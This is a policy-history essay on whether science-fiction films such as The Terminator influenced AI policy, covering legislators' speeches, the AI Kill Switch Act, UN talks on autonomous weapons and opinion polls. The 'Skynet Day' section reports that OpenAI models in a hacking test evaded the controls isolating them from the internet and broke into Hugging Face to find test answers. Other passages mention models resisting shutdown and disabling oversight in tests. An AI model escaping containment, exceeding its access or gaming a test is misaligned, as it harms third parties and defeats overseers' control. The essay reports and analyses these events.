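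A film can also give officials a good moment to promote work they are already doing. In a November 1983 memo to his staff, *Computer Security Within NSA* (Faurer, 1983), NSA director Lincoln Faurer referred to a "recent wave of publicity" and called it an opportune time to reaffirm a mission the agency had accepted two years earlier. He did not name *WarGames*, and much of the publicity came from the 414s, but he could use the attention from either source to get his managers to take computer security seriously.

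There is no good evidence that either president changed his mind. Weinberg rejects the idea that films altered Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says Reagan had formed his views well before the Camp David screenings. A 2018 Washington Times article says *WarGames* weighed on Reagan's mind, and links his fear of an accidental launch to his support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. But Reagan had announced the programme in March 1983, more than two months before he saw the film.

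Weinberg goes too far, though, when he says Reagan watched films essentially for entertainment. In October 1983 the president saw *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan (1983) wrote in *Diary Entry* that day that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The following month, American Pershing II nuclear missiles began arriving in West Germany, as planned.

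## What do legislators do with The Terminator when they cite it?

Legislators mostly use fiction in speeches. They cannot order a study the week after a film alarms them, as Reagan could after *WarGames*. Some use a rogue machine to illustrate what could go wrong. Others say that AI has caught up with science fiction, or dismiss a danger as science fiction to justify not dealing with it.

Legislators don't always name a film. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders and the British MP Iqbal Mohamed all spoke only of "science fiction" in major speeches on AI. The Conservative peer Lord Ranger did name *The Terminator* in a speech, and went on to question a bill to regulate AI.

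### A picture of what could go wrong

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing on AI regulation on 25 July 2023 by saying that people at home kept telling him AI was "scary". He would mention cures for diseases and help with climate change, but "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" held their attention, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

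This is fairly good evidence of what his constituents pictured, but Blumenthal mentioned causes other than films. He had opened an earlier hearing with a clone of his voice reading text written by ChatGPT, and he said this had deeply frightened many people. He also told the day's three expert witnesses that their written testimony, which discussed dangers as grave as human extinction, reinforced the nightmares.

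Blumenthal wanted a new agency that would write rules and fund research into countermeasures. His two examples of what it should guard against were an AI "programmed to resist any turning off" and one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that isn't happening. Both scenarios are familiar from films; the first resembles HAL and the second *WarGames*. But he had just read three experts' warnings, which are a likelier source than the films. Most of his other proposals, such as outside testing and labels on AI-generated content, also make sense without a rogue machine.

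Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, spoke next. "You want to talk about a dystopia?" he asked, and described a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and act as governments unto themselves. He and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that social media firms have. The two senators supported the same bill despite telling quite different stories about the future, which suggests that the stories did little to determine their policy.

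### "Not science fiction"

Blumenthal used fiction in a second way in the same opening statement. "The future is not science fiction or fantasy," he said. "It's not even the future. It's here and now." The Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* puts these lines at the top, before any mention of the agency.

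The comparison makes a danger sound urgent, but it can blur the difference between what AI does now and what it may do later. Almost immediately after saying "here and now", Blumenthal noted that several witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers in about two years. Both statements can be true if they refer to different dangers, but a listener who hears only that science fiction has come true cannot tell which dangers already exist.

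Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was more careful in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026. He told colleagues that some very knowledgeable people feared that "what was once seen as science fiction could soon become a reality", with AI escaping human control and threatening the human race. He later said, "I know this may sound like science fiction", and then cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had told him there was a real chance of people losing control to AI. According to the Congressional Record, he named no film in the speech.

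Sanders mentioned science fiction to answer an objection before anyone could make it. Without those two references, his case would still have rested on Hinton and on researchers he had met in California, who told him that the companies were building the plane as they flew it. He spent much longer on jobs than on loss of control, citing his own committee report that automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in a decade. He also covered teenagers' attachment to chatbots and the electricity that data centres use. He proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which he hoped would give democracy time to catch up.

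By the autumn, Sanders wanted a measure aimed much more specifically at loss of control. On 23 September he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every area, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Scripps News). Fiction is a poor explanation for this change, because Sanders already knew the science fiction comparison in February, when he asked only for the moratorium, and several AI companies disclosed real incidents between then and September.

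In Britain, the independent MP Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. He divided his speech into the good, the bad and "the potential end of the world". He said the idea of developers losing control "is not science fiction; it is the stated concern of the scientists" who build AI, and quoted Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in support.

Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, shows that Mohamed thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI, the author of a book on superintelligence and another colleague for helping him prepare. He also urged every MP to read PauseAI's briefing. This help is a more direct documented influence on the speech than *The Terminator*, though the film may also have influenced him. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP who spoke after him, noticed campaigners from another group, ControlAI, in the public gallery. She said nobody had to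 be "a catastrophist or conspiracy theorist" to worry about machines whose workings people do not fully understand.

### Calling a danger science fiction

Mohamed and Sanders had good reason to expect the objection. At a Senate hearing on 12 September 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told Blumenthal that uncontrollable AI was science fiction. Blumenthal had declared seven weeks earlier that the future was not science fiction. He asked Dally how to keep uncontrollable AI fictional, according to a summary of the hearing by the consultancy Tiber Creek Group (2023). Dally was an expert, but his employer sells the chips that AI runs on, so he had an interest in calming senators who were considering a licensing system.

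The economist Samuel Hammond disputed such dismissals at a House hearing on 17 September 2025. He testified that every leading American AI company was explicitly trying to build superintelligence. Some people "dismiss this as science fiction or marketing hype", he said in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), but the companies' leaders were "deadly serious". Their sincerity is a reasonable answer to the charge of hype, though it doesn't prove that they will succeed.

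Lord Ranger made the most elaborate use of fiction. On 22 March 2024 the House of Lords debated a bill by Lord Holmes, another Conservative, to create a single AI Authority. Ranger said that Hollywood had long ago planted "seeds of fear and fascination" in people of his generation. He recalled HAL's "unnerving subservience", although HAL kills most of its crew. He also cited the robot Maximilian from Disney's *The Black Hole*, the computer-generated woman in the comedy *Weird Science*, and Skynet, which he called "the ultimate hellish future of machine intelligence taking over the world".

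He then set the films aside, telling the Lords that his answer to what people should fear was "not from the world of Hollywood science fiction". He feared that a few organisations would control AI and that governments would extend their own power through well-meant regulation. He doubted that one authority could oversee the other regulators, monitor risks across the economy and encourage innovation at once, and he opposed putting health warnings on AI products. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) contains a legislator's unusual first-hand report that films had shaped how he felt about AI, but they don't seem to have made him more willing to regulate it.

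Ranger also suggested that the films had influenced the people who build AI. He said they had "helped to fan the flames" in the minds of engineers and "super-geeks", many of whom now run the biggest technology firms. He gave no evidence for this, and in context the flames could mean enthusiasm as easily as fear. The headline of Lynch's (2024) news agency report in *The Independent*, *Hollywood has 'helped to fan flames of fear about AI', peers hear*, put "fear" inside the quotation marks, although Ranger had not used that phrase. The report also opened with Hollywood and mentioned Lord Holmes's proposed watchdog only in the third paragraph.

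On 29 June 2023, Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former minister, told the House of Commons a story about a military drone that earned points for destroying targets. When its human controller told it to hold back, it decided to kill him, and when told not to do that, it attacked the control tower. "That is the stuff of nightmares," Warman said, and then revealed that no such experiment had taken place. An American colonel had told the story and was later said to have misspoken.

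Warman pointed out that, a few seconds earlier, some MPs might have believed the false report of a drone's revolt. He named no film in his speech, but the report is a short menace story, and he told it to show how easily such stories damage public trust. He ended by arguing that the greatest risk was failing to use AI. His example worked as a warning against credulity, but one false report is little evidence that a real system could not behave in a similar way.

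### Nobody seems to have counted

Nobody appears to have systematically counted references to films or science fiction in Congress or Parliament. Selected quotations can show that each use exists, but not how common it is, whether one party favours it, or whether members who cite films vote differently from those who don't.

Quotations are also bad at showing change. In an invented example, members give 200 speeches on AI one year and 800 the next, and mention science fiction in 40 of them the first year and 80 the second. The number of speeches that mention it doubles, but their share falls from 20 per cent to 10. Someone who finds quotations by searching for "Terminator" could mistake the increase for growing alarm, because the search misses the hundreds of speeches that don't use the word.

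A proper count would start with every speech on AI over a fixed period and record each speaker's aim as well as their words. The aim matters because Blumenthal mentioned science fiction to raise alarm, while Dally mentioned it to calm people.

### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026 journalists got a real event to compare with the films. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was internally testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual restrictions reduced. OpenAI's technical report (2026) describes how models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

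The main part of the incident began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), though related activity went back to May. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models behind the agent system were its own.

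Five days later, Kellman and Bahr (2026) called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July in the Associated Press article *James Cameron tried to warn us*. They did not say who had coined the name or how many people used it. The date is also strange, because by 22 July the break-in was more than a week old and both companies had already disclosed their part in it. The day seems to commemorate people's reaction to the news.

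Kellman and Bahr compared the incident with the alien queen working out how to use a lift in *Aliens*, the velociraptors opening doors in *Jurassic Park*, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. These comparisons capture the shock of finding that a barrier doesn't hold. The comparison with Skynet is much worse, as they admitted: "To be clear, the 'Skynet' of the 'Terminator' movies is not at hand." They also doubted that Cameron had meant to warn anyone, since according to legend the film began with a fever dream during food poisoning.

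OpenAI's models were misaligned but not hostile. They were trying to do well in a test, which makes them closer to the computer in *WarGames* that keeps trying to win its game than to Skynet, which attacks people to protect itself.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. They would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut the system down, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

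The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict its system or shut it down after a "covered incident". The definition includes a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

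Some reporters presented the bill as a response to the OpenAI incident. The Next Web wrote that the timing was "not a coincidence". *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, said more mildly that the sponsors had acted "in light of" OpenAI's admission.

But every page of the text that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July 2026, 1:07 p.m. As Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out, that was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That week began on Monday 13 July, so it is very unlikely that Lieu's staff knew about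 the intrusion when the text was stamped.

Drafting therefore began before the incident became public, and almost certainly without knowledge of it. It is harder to establish whether drafting began before the incident itself. The stamp falls on the last day of the peak, but fifteen pages of legislation take longer than a morning to write, and a number in the footer probably marks the document as the thirteenth version. Work may well have started before 8 July. The incident could still have affected when the sponsors announced the bill, and it certainly affected how they promoted it.

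The bill more likely originated in an earlier event. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu complained that Washington had improvised with a trade law never designed for AI emergencies, and his bill would provide a procedure with steps short of a shutdown. Moran had also introduced a bill in June on reporting AI incidents. In 2023, Lieu had already co-sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own.

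In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors cited both the OpenAI incident and the Anthropic episode and said the bill addressed the problems they had caused. Neither clearly falls under the bill's emergency power. The definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately probe a system for flaws, and OpenAI's models were taking a test. The government could argue that red-teaming must happen in a controlled environment and that the models had left theirs. The Anthropic case is harder to fit because the definition doesn't list a person getting around a model's safeguards. This mismatch is further evidence that nobody wrote the bill around the July incident.

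Neither the sponsors nor the campaign groups quoted in their announcement mentioned a film. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to brakes, "the reason cars go fast", and Moran spoke of stewardship. Connor Leahy of ControlAI came closest to a story about dangerous machines when he raised the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, but he mentioned it as a problem that would need more work. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute raised the idea of machines that resist being shut down, but his source was controlled tests in which advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere.

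Lieu (2026) made a point of rejecting the idea of an evil machine in *AI is already too powerful*, a newspaper article published on 14 August. He wrote that the OpenAI model was not malicious but "just trying to finish its homework", and that this should scare people more. If he sent his son out with $4 for a gallon of milk that now cost $5, the boy would come home without milk rather than rob a bank. Lieu argued that an AI agent fixed on its goal lacks this common sense.

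Lieu argued that kill switches were ordinary equipment in factories, subways and jet skis, and compared a government shutdown order to a recall of unsafe cars or contaminated food. These arguments don't depend on *The Terminator*, but his rhetoric is closer to the film. He concluded, "Humans must remain in control. Not the machines," and the title AI Kill Switch Act invites the comparison he avoided making.

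A hostile columnist made the Terminator comparison for him within a day. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) said the bill would require a switch to turn AI off "if it turns into Skynet and decides to slaughter the human race". He admitted he was exaggerating, "but not by much". He listed the bill's real triggers accurately, then added robots that travel through time to assassinate John Connor, the resistance leader in the films. Charles used Skynet to make the response look silly, whereas Kellman and Bahr used it to make the incident vivid.

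His serious complaint was that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill does require the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, find that a covered incident has occurred and choose a proportionate response. But the company's first appeal would go to the same Secretary, the order would stay in force during the appeal, and the appeal would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. A court is unlikely to be much help until the appeal has been refused. A critic can make a respectable case against giving one official that much power without relying on Skynet.

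The phrase "kill switch" also caused trouble abroad. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a kill switch on American technology, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Foreign governments had watched Washington abruptly restrict new models and feared it might cut off their access too.

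In a CNBC interview on 6 August, Lieu said Congress needed to get the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) "across the finish line this year" (reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In late August the tracking site PolicyRisk still listed the bill as in committee. By September Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bipartisan AI safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). If H.R. 9917 does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

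## Did killer-robot films shape the talks on autonomous weapons?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Of all international negotiations on AI, these talks are the most likely to have been shaped by fiction. Their subject is closer than any other in AI policy to the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a machine tracks people down and kills them. Newspapers used the film to illustrate their coverage of the talks from the start, and the main group lobbying for a treaty has "killer robots" in its name.

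The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The weapons under discussion are usually described as able to identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once activated, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Such a weapon needs no mind or human shape. Governments disagree about whether the existing laws of war are enough to control these weapons or a new treaty is needed. Supporters of a treaty object in principle to a machine deciding who dies, and they also fear the weapons' effects. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists an arms race and a lower threshold for starting wars among the dangers.

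### A name for newspapers

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. One of its founders, Human Rights Watch, had already used the phrase "killer robots" in the title of a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The phrase is attractive to campaigners because it is easier to understand than the diplomats' term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and suggests why they object to the weapons.

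The drawback is that people also think they know what a killer robot looks like. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, says in Intagliata's *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* that "we are not talking about Terminator" but about much simpler technologies, many of them already under development. Bächle and Bareis (2025) point out in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that the official term can refer to anything from a drone to a robot soldier or a computer virus. They argue that people fill in what the term leaves open with imagined futures, some of which come from science fiction.

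### What Carpenter saw in the campaign

Some sceptics went further and blamed fiction for the fear itself. The writer Joshua Foust thought that concern about autonomous weapons was partly cultural, because *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Matrix* had taught Americans that autonomous robots are deadly. The political scientist Charli Carpenter quoted him in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, as an example of the argument that Hollywood had primed the public with an unfounded fear.

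Carpenter used better evidence than film plots in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading campaigners in depth and attended key campaign events as a participant-observer, taking part in them as well as studying them. She complained that other scholars had often asserted that popular culture affects global policy but had rarely checked.

She found that the campaigners used science fiction and also feared it. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, used it in two posts in 2014. She published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" in February, when a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" in May, six days before the first Geneva meeting. *RoboCop* was a shrewd choice because it is as much about lobbying as about dangerous machines. In the film, a company tries to overturn a law that keeps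 armed robots off American streets.

Campaigners feared ridicule. A campaigner who wants a government to sign a treaty has to persuade cautious officials that the problem is real, and an opponent can undo much of that work with a joke about time travel. The risk was greatest when the talks opened in 2014. The Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares recalls in *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* that the idea of killer robots still felt closer to science fiction than to an imminent problem at the time.

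At that first meeting, delegates from 87 countries spoke and asked questions. Campaigners gave them legal, moral and practical arguments and asked for "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack, according to Carpenter's *The Skynet Factor* in Good Authority. The science fiction was mostly in the press coverage. A *Wall Street Journal* blog announced "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", after the subtitle of the second Terminator film, and *The Economist* had asked the year before, "Terminator or Robocop?" In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributed most of the "sci-fi framing" to journalists and independent bloggers, not to the campaign groups.

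That division is less clear than it looks. An organisation called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots should expect picture editors to use images of the Terminator, and it gains the publicity without having to mention the film. The campaigners also wanted to be taken seriously, which gave them a reason to play down fiction when a researcher asked about it. But Carpenter watched them at work as well as interviewing them, and they argued about law and ethics in Geneva.

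She also noticed a smaller effect. People who work on the same policy problem use science fiction jokes to ease the tension in ugly arguments and to remind one another that they belong to the same nerdy group, even when they disagree about nearly everything else. The jokes may well have made some meetings friendlier, but it is hard to see how they would have changed a country's vote.

Interviews with campaigners can't show where the public got its fears, but a survey experiment described in Good Authority found that killer-robot fiction had no significant effect on the general population.

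### The good Terminator

Foust assumes that the films have one message, but in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) the villain is an advanced Terminator and the hero is an older model that obeys human orders. The human resistance captures the older Terminator, reprograms it and sends it back in time to protect the boy who will grow up to lead them. The boy orders it not to kill anyone. Later it wrecks a crowd of police cars with a machine gun, then checks that nobody has died.

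In a study published in 2023, the international relations scholars Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode identified the stories about intelligent machines in the first two Terminator films. They then looked for the same stories in the written contributions that the United States, which opposes a binding treaty, made to the Geneva talks between 2014 and 2022. They interpreted what each passage meant instead of searching for film titles, so an American paper could match a film without naming it.

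The protective machine of the second film was more prominent in these papers than the assassin of the first. Watts and Bode call it the "machine guardian". It protects people from physical harm, carries out the orders of human decision-makers, and uses force with superhuman accuracy. American diplomats presented autonomous weapons as having all three traits.

Watts and Bode conclude that stories from the same two films can support either side. Someone who pictures the Terminator from the first film will want to ban the weapon, while someone who pictures the one from the second may want to buy it. You therefore can't infer much about a delegate's position from knowing that they have *The Terminator* in mind. This contradicts the usual account, in which the films frighten people into demanding regulation.

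The study offers much less on whether the Americans got the idea from the film. The US Navy's Phalanx gun fits the description of a machine guardian rather well. It protects a ship's crew, fires by itself only after a human has set it to do so, and can shoot down a missile faster than any sailor could react. It entered service in 1980, four years before the first *Terminator* film and eleven before the second. Military lawyers also had their own reason to talk about accuracy, because the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A diplomat who had never seen the films could have written the same papers. The resemblance Watts and Bode found refutes the claim that these films can only feed fear, but it isn't evidence that *Terminator 2* influenced American policy.

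### American officials and the film's name

Outside the Geneva papers, American officials have openly referred to *The Terminator*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the question of what happens when a machine that can inflict lethal harm is also guided by artificial intelligence. The phrase is part of what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the "rhetorical repertoires" of defence officials.

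When Selva coined his memorable name for the problem, the Pentagon had already had a policy on it for more than three years. A directive of November 2012 required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. In 2017 Selva took a similar position, telling senators that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. His reference to the film brought the problem publicity, but there is no sign that it led to a new policy.

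In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Christopher Ford (2020) complained that the subject had quickly acquired "its shopworn clichés and armchair experts". He asked who could discuss these weapons without thinking of Skynet, and accused activists of building their message around such film images because they provoke emotion and cut debate short.

Ford was the Assistant Secretary of State for International Security and Nonproliferation, the title given in his paper's introduction. At the time, he was also performing the duties of the more senior Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, whose office published the paper.

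His accusation fits badly with his own quotations. In the passages he quotes, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objects that machines lack compassion, cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate, and leave nobody clearly responsible for mistakes. None of these objections depends on Skynet. The accusation also fits badly with Carpenter's observation that journalists and bloggers did most of the framing, although he has a point about the campaign's name.

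Ford's better arguments don't depend on the films either. He doubted that "meaningful human control" could be a clear legal test, because human involvement is a matter of degree. An anti-tank shell may scan the ground as it falls and pick its own target, but people have programmed it to recognise tanks and decided where to fire it. He also thought the setting mattered, since an autonomous weapon hunting submarines in the deep sea endangers far fewer civilians than one in a city. And he asked how anyone would verify a ban. Two drones could have identical hardware, including a radio link to a base, even if only one needed a human's permission to fire. The difference would be in the software, which a government is unlikely to hand over to inspectors and could change after they leave.

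These are serious difficulties that supporters of a treaty have to answer. By starting with Skynet, Ford made his opponents look naive before he reached their arguments, much as Kaja Kallas had invoked *The Terminator* against the European Parliament's robotics report. He also changed the subject, since whether an army will release cheap drones that mistake farmers for soldiers does not depend on whether a defence network will become self-aware. Ford did concede that the weapons raise real policy questions and should not be left "entirely to dystopic science fiction".

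### France, India, Japan and the United States

Films might still affect the talks indirectly, by frightening voters who then pressure their governments. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, studied the first step, whether films frighten voters. In December 2022 and January 2023, the polling company YouGov put their ten questions to just over 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States.

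The researchers described four kinds of story about AI in war. In "dominance", AI produces smarter weapons that strengthen a country's armed forces. In "uprising", a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. The third kind is about machines that raise doubts over what it means to be human, and the fourth is about machines that serve as companions or guardians. Dominance was the best-known story in every country, and the one respondents most often said had influenced their thinking. Uprising, the plot of *The Terminator*, came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence.

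In Japan, 34 per cent of respondents said that none of the four stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture when the researchers asked what the four stories had left out. Many of these were Indian films, such as *Enthiran* (2010), known in Hindi as *Robot*, in which a scientist builds an android for the army and it turns on people after a rival tampers with it. One French respondent wrote as if Isaac Asimov's three laws were regulations in force, and was distressed that "the military lobby" was prepared to break them.

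When people answered in their own words, they often worried that the wrong people would use AI weapons or that the weapons would malfunction, rather than that machines would revolt. Bode and colleagues concluded from this that "the popular Terminator image might be less influential than widely assumed."

Bode and colleagues also asked whether portrayals in popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating autonomous weapons. In India 57 per cent said yes, as did 51 per cent of Americans and 39 per cent of the French. In Japan 51 per cent were unsure. These figures are weaker evidence of fiction's influence than they seem, because many people could not explain their answers. When asked to, 42 per cent in the United States said they didn't know, as did 50 per cent in India, 58 per cent in France and 76 per cent in Japan. Most of those who did explain favoured regulation without mentioning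 any story. People are poor judges of where their opinions come from, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions demanded a lot of introspection. They did not design the survey to establish causes, and say they cannot firmly judge how far popular culture affects attitudes to regulation.

The governments' positions make it look even less likely that films influenced the talks indirectly, by frightening the public into pushing for a treaty. India and the United States, where respondents most often said popular culture had influenced them, both oppose new international law on these weapons. France is more moderate, and Japan moved from wait-and-see to siding with the United States. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but this is close to the opposite of what we would expect if films had worked that way.

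### The decision of November 2026

On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work in Geneva and agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but reported that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

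On 21 November, the countries in the convention agreed to start developing rules, with two years to draw up a text. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of AI weapons and want fewer limits on building them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Campaigners had hoped for formal treaty negotiations and saw the outcome as a delay.

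Supporters of new rules based their case on real events. Human Rights Watch cited growing reports that armies are already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield. In a joint statement quoted in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross said such weapons are "not part of a distant future". The AI publication Transformer argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the war in Ukraine shows they are "no longer science fiction". Like the legislators who say the same about AI in general, these advocates mention fiction, if at all, only to say that the technology is already real.

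The official texts contain one trace of the problem. One of the eleven guiding principles that the countries in the talks adopted in 2019 is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise these weapons, or treat them as human. The principle mentions no film, and people imagine machines as human even without films. But the diplomats evidently thought the image of a robot soldier with a will of its own was common enough to warn against. If films influenced the wording at all, they did so as an example of what to avoid.

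None of the documented steps towards the November decision relied on fiction. Fiction's influence is most plausible in the campaign's early days, when a name that recalled famous films helped reporters to notice a technical subject. That attention may have helped to get the weapons onto the agenda, though nobody has measured how much. Countries did not need such attention to ban blinding laser weapons under the same convention in 1995, before any army had used them widely. No film about those lasers was nearly as famous as *The Terminator*. The lasers were easier to define than autonomous weapons, though, and probably easier for armies to give up.

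The convention's procedure limits what public alarm can achieve, whatever its source. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News explains. Before the November meeting, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Most countries at the meeting supported them, but they still had to settle for wording that Russia and the United States would accept.

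## What do polls reveal about films and fear of AI?

If films frighten people about AI, the effect should show up in public opinion. Fear of AI is common in the United States, whatever its cause. In September 2026, 73 per cent of American adults were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

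Other polls found a similar mood. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC carried out in the same month. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent more excited than concerned.

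Figures like these do not by themselves show whether films make people more afraid of AI. A respondent who says she is very concerned may be thinking of Skynet, or just as easily of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings or the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

### Who worries, and about what

Some poll results count against the idea that *The Terminator* frightened the public. Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose the humans and 33 per cent the agents. A third is still a large share, but the threat in the usual menace story worried considerably fewer people than human malice did. Bode and colleagues found a similar pattern when respondents in four countries described their worries about AI weapons in their own words.

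Old films also cannot easily explain a recent rise in worry about AI, any more than they could in the spring of 2023. In a 2018 Gallup survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), 76 per cent of Americans believed AI would have a positive impact on their lives. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Pew's 2021 wording was slightly different, and Gallup asked a different question, so the size of the change is uncertain. Perhaps the films had little effect until products such as ChatGPT made them seem relevant, in which case the products caused much of the rise.

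Worry about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about it, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Both groups had had decades to see the same films, so party politics is a likelier reason for the split, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and liberals tend to distrust him.

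Differences by age suggest the same conclusion. Americans under 30 are more concerned than those over 60 about how fast AI is developing, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune. Everyone in the younger group was born after the first two *Terminator* films came out.

People still mention the film, though. The same article quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, who brought up a movie called "Terminator" in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". "People relate to that," he said. But his main concern was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Theusch is only one interviewee, but his comments show how a person can associate AI with the film while worrying mostly about something else.

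### Polls that ask about fiction

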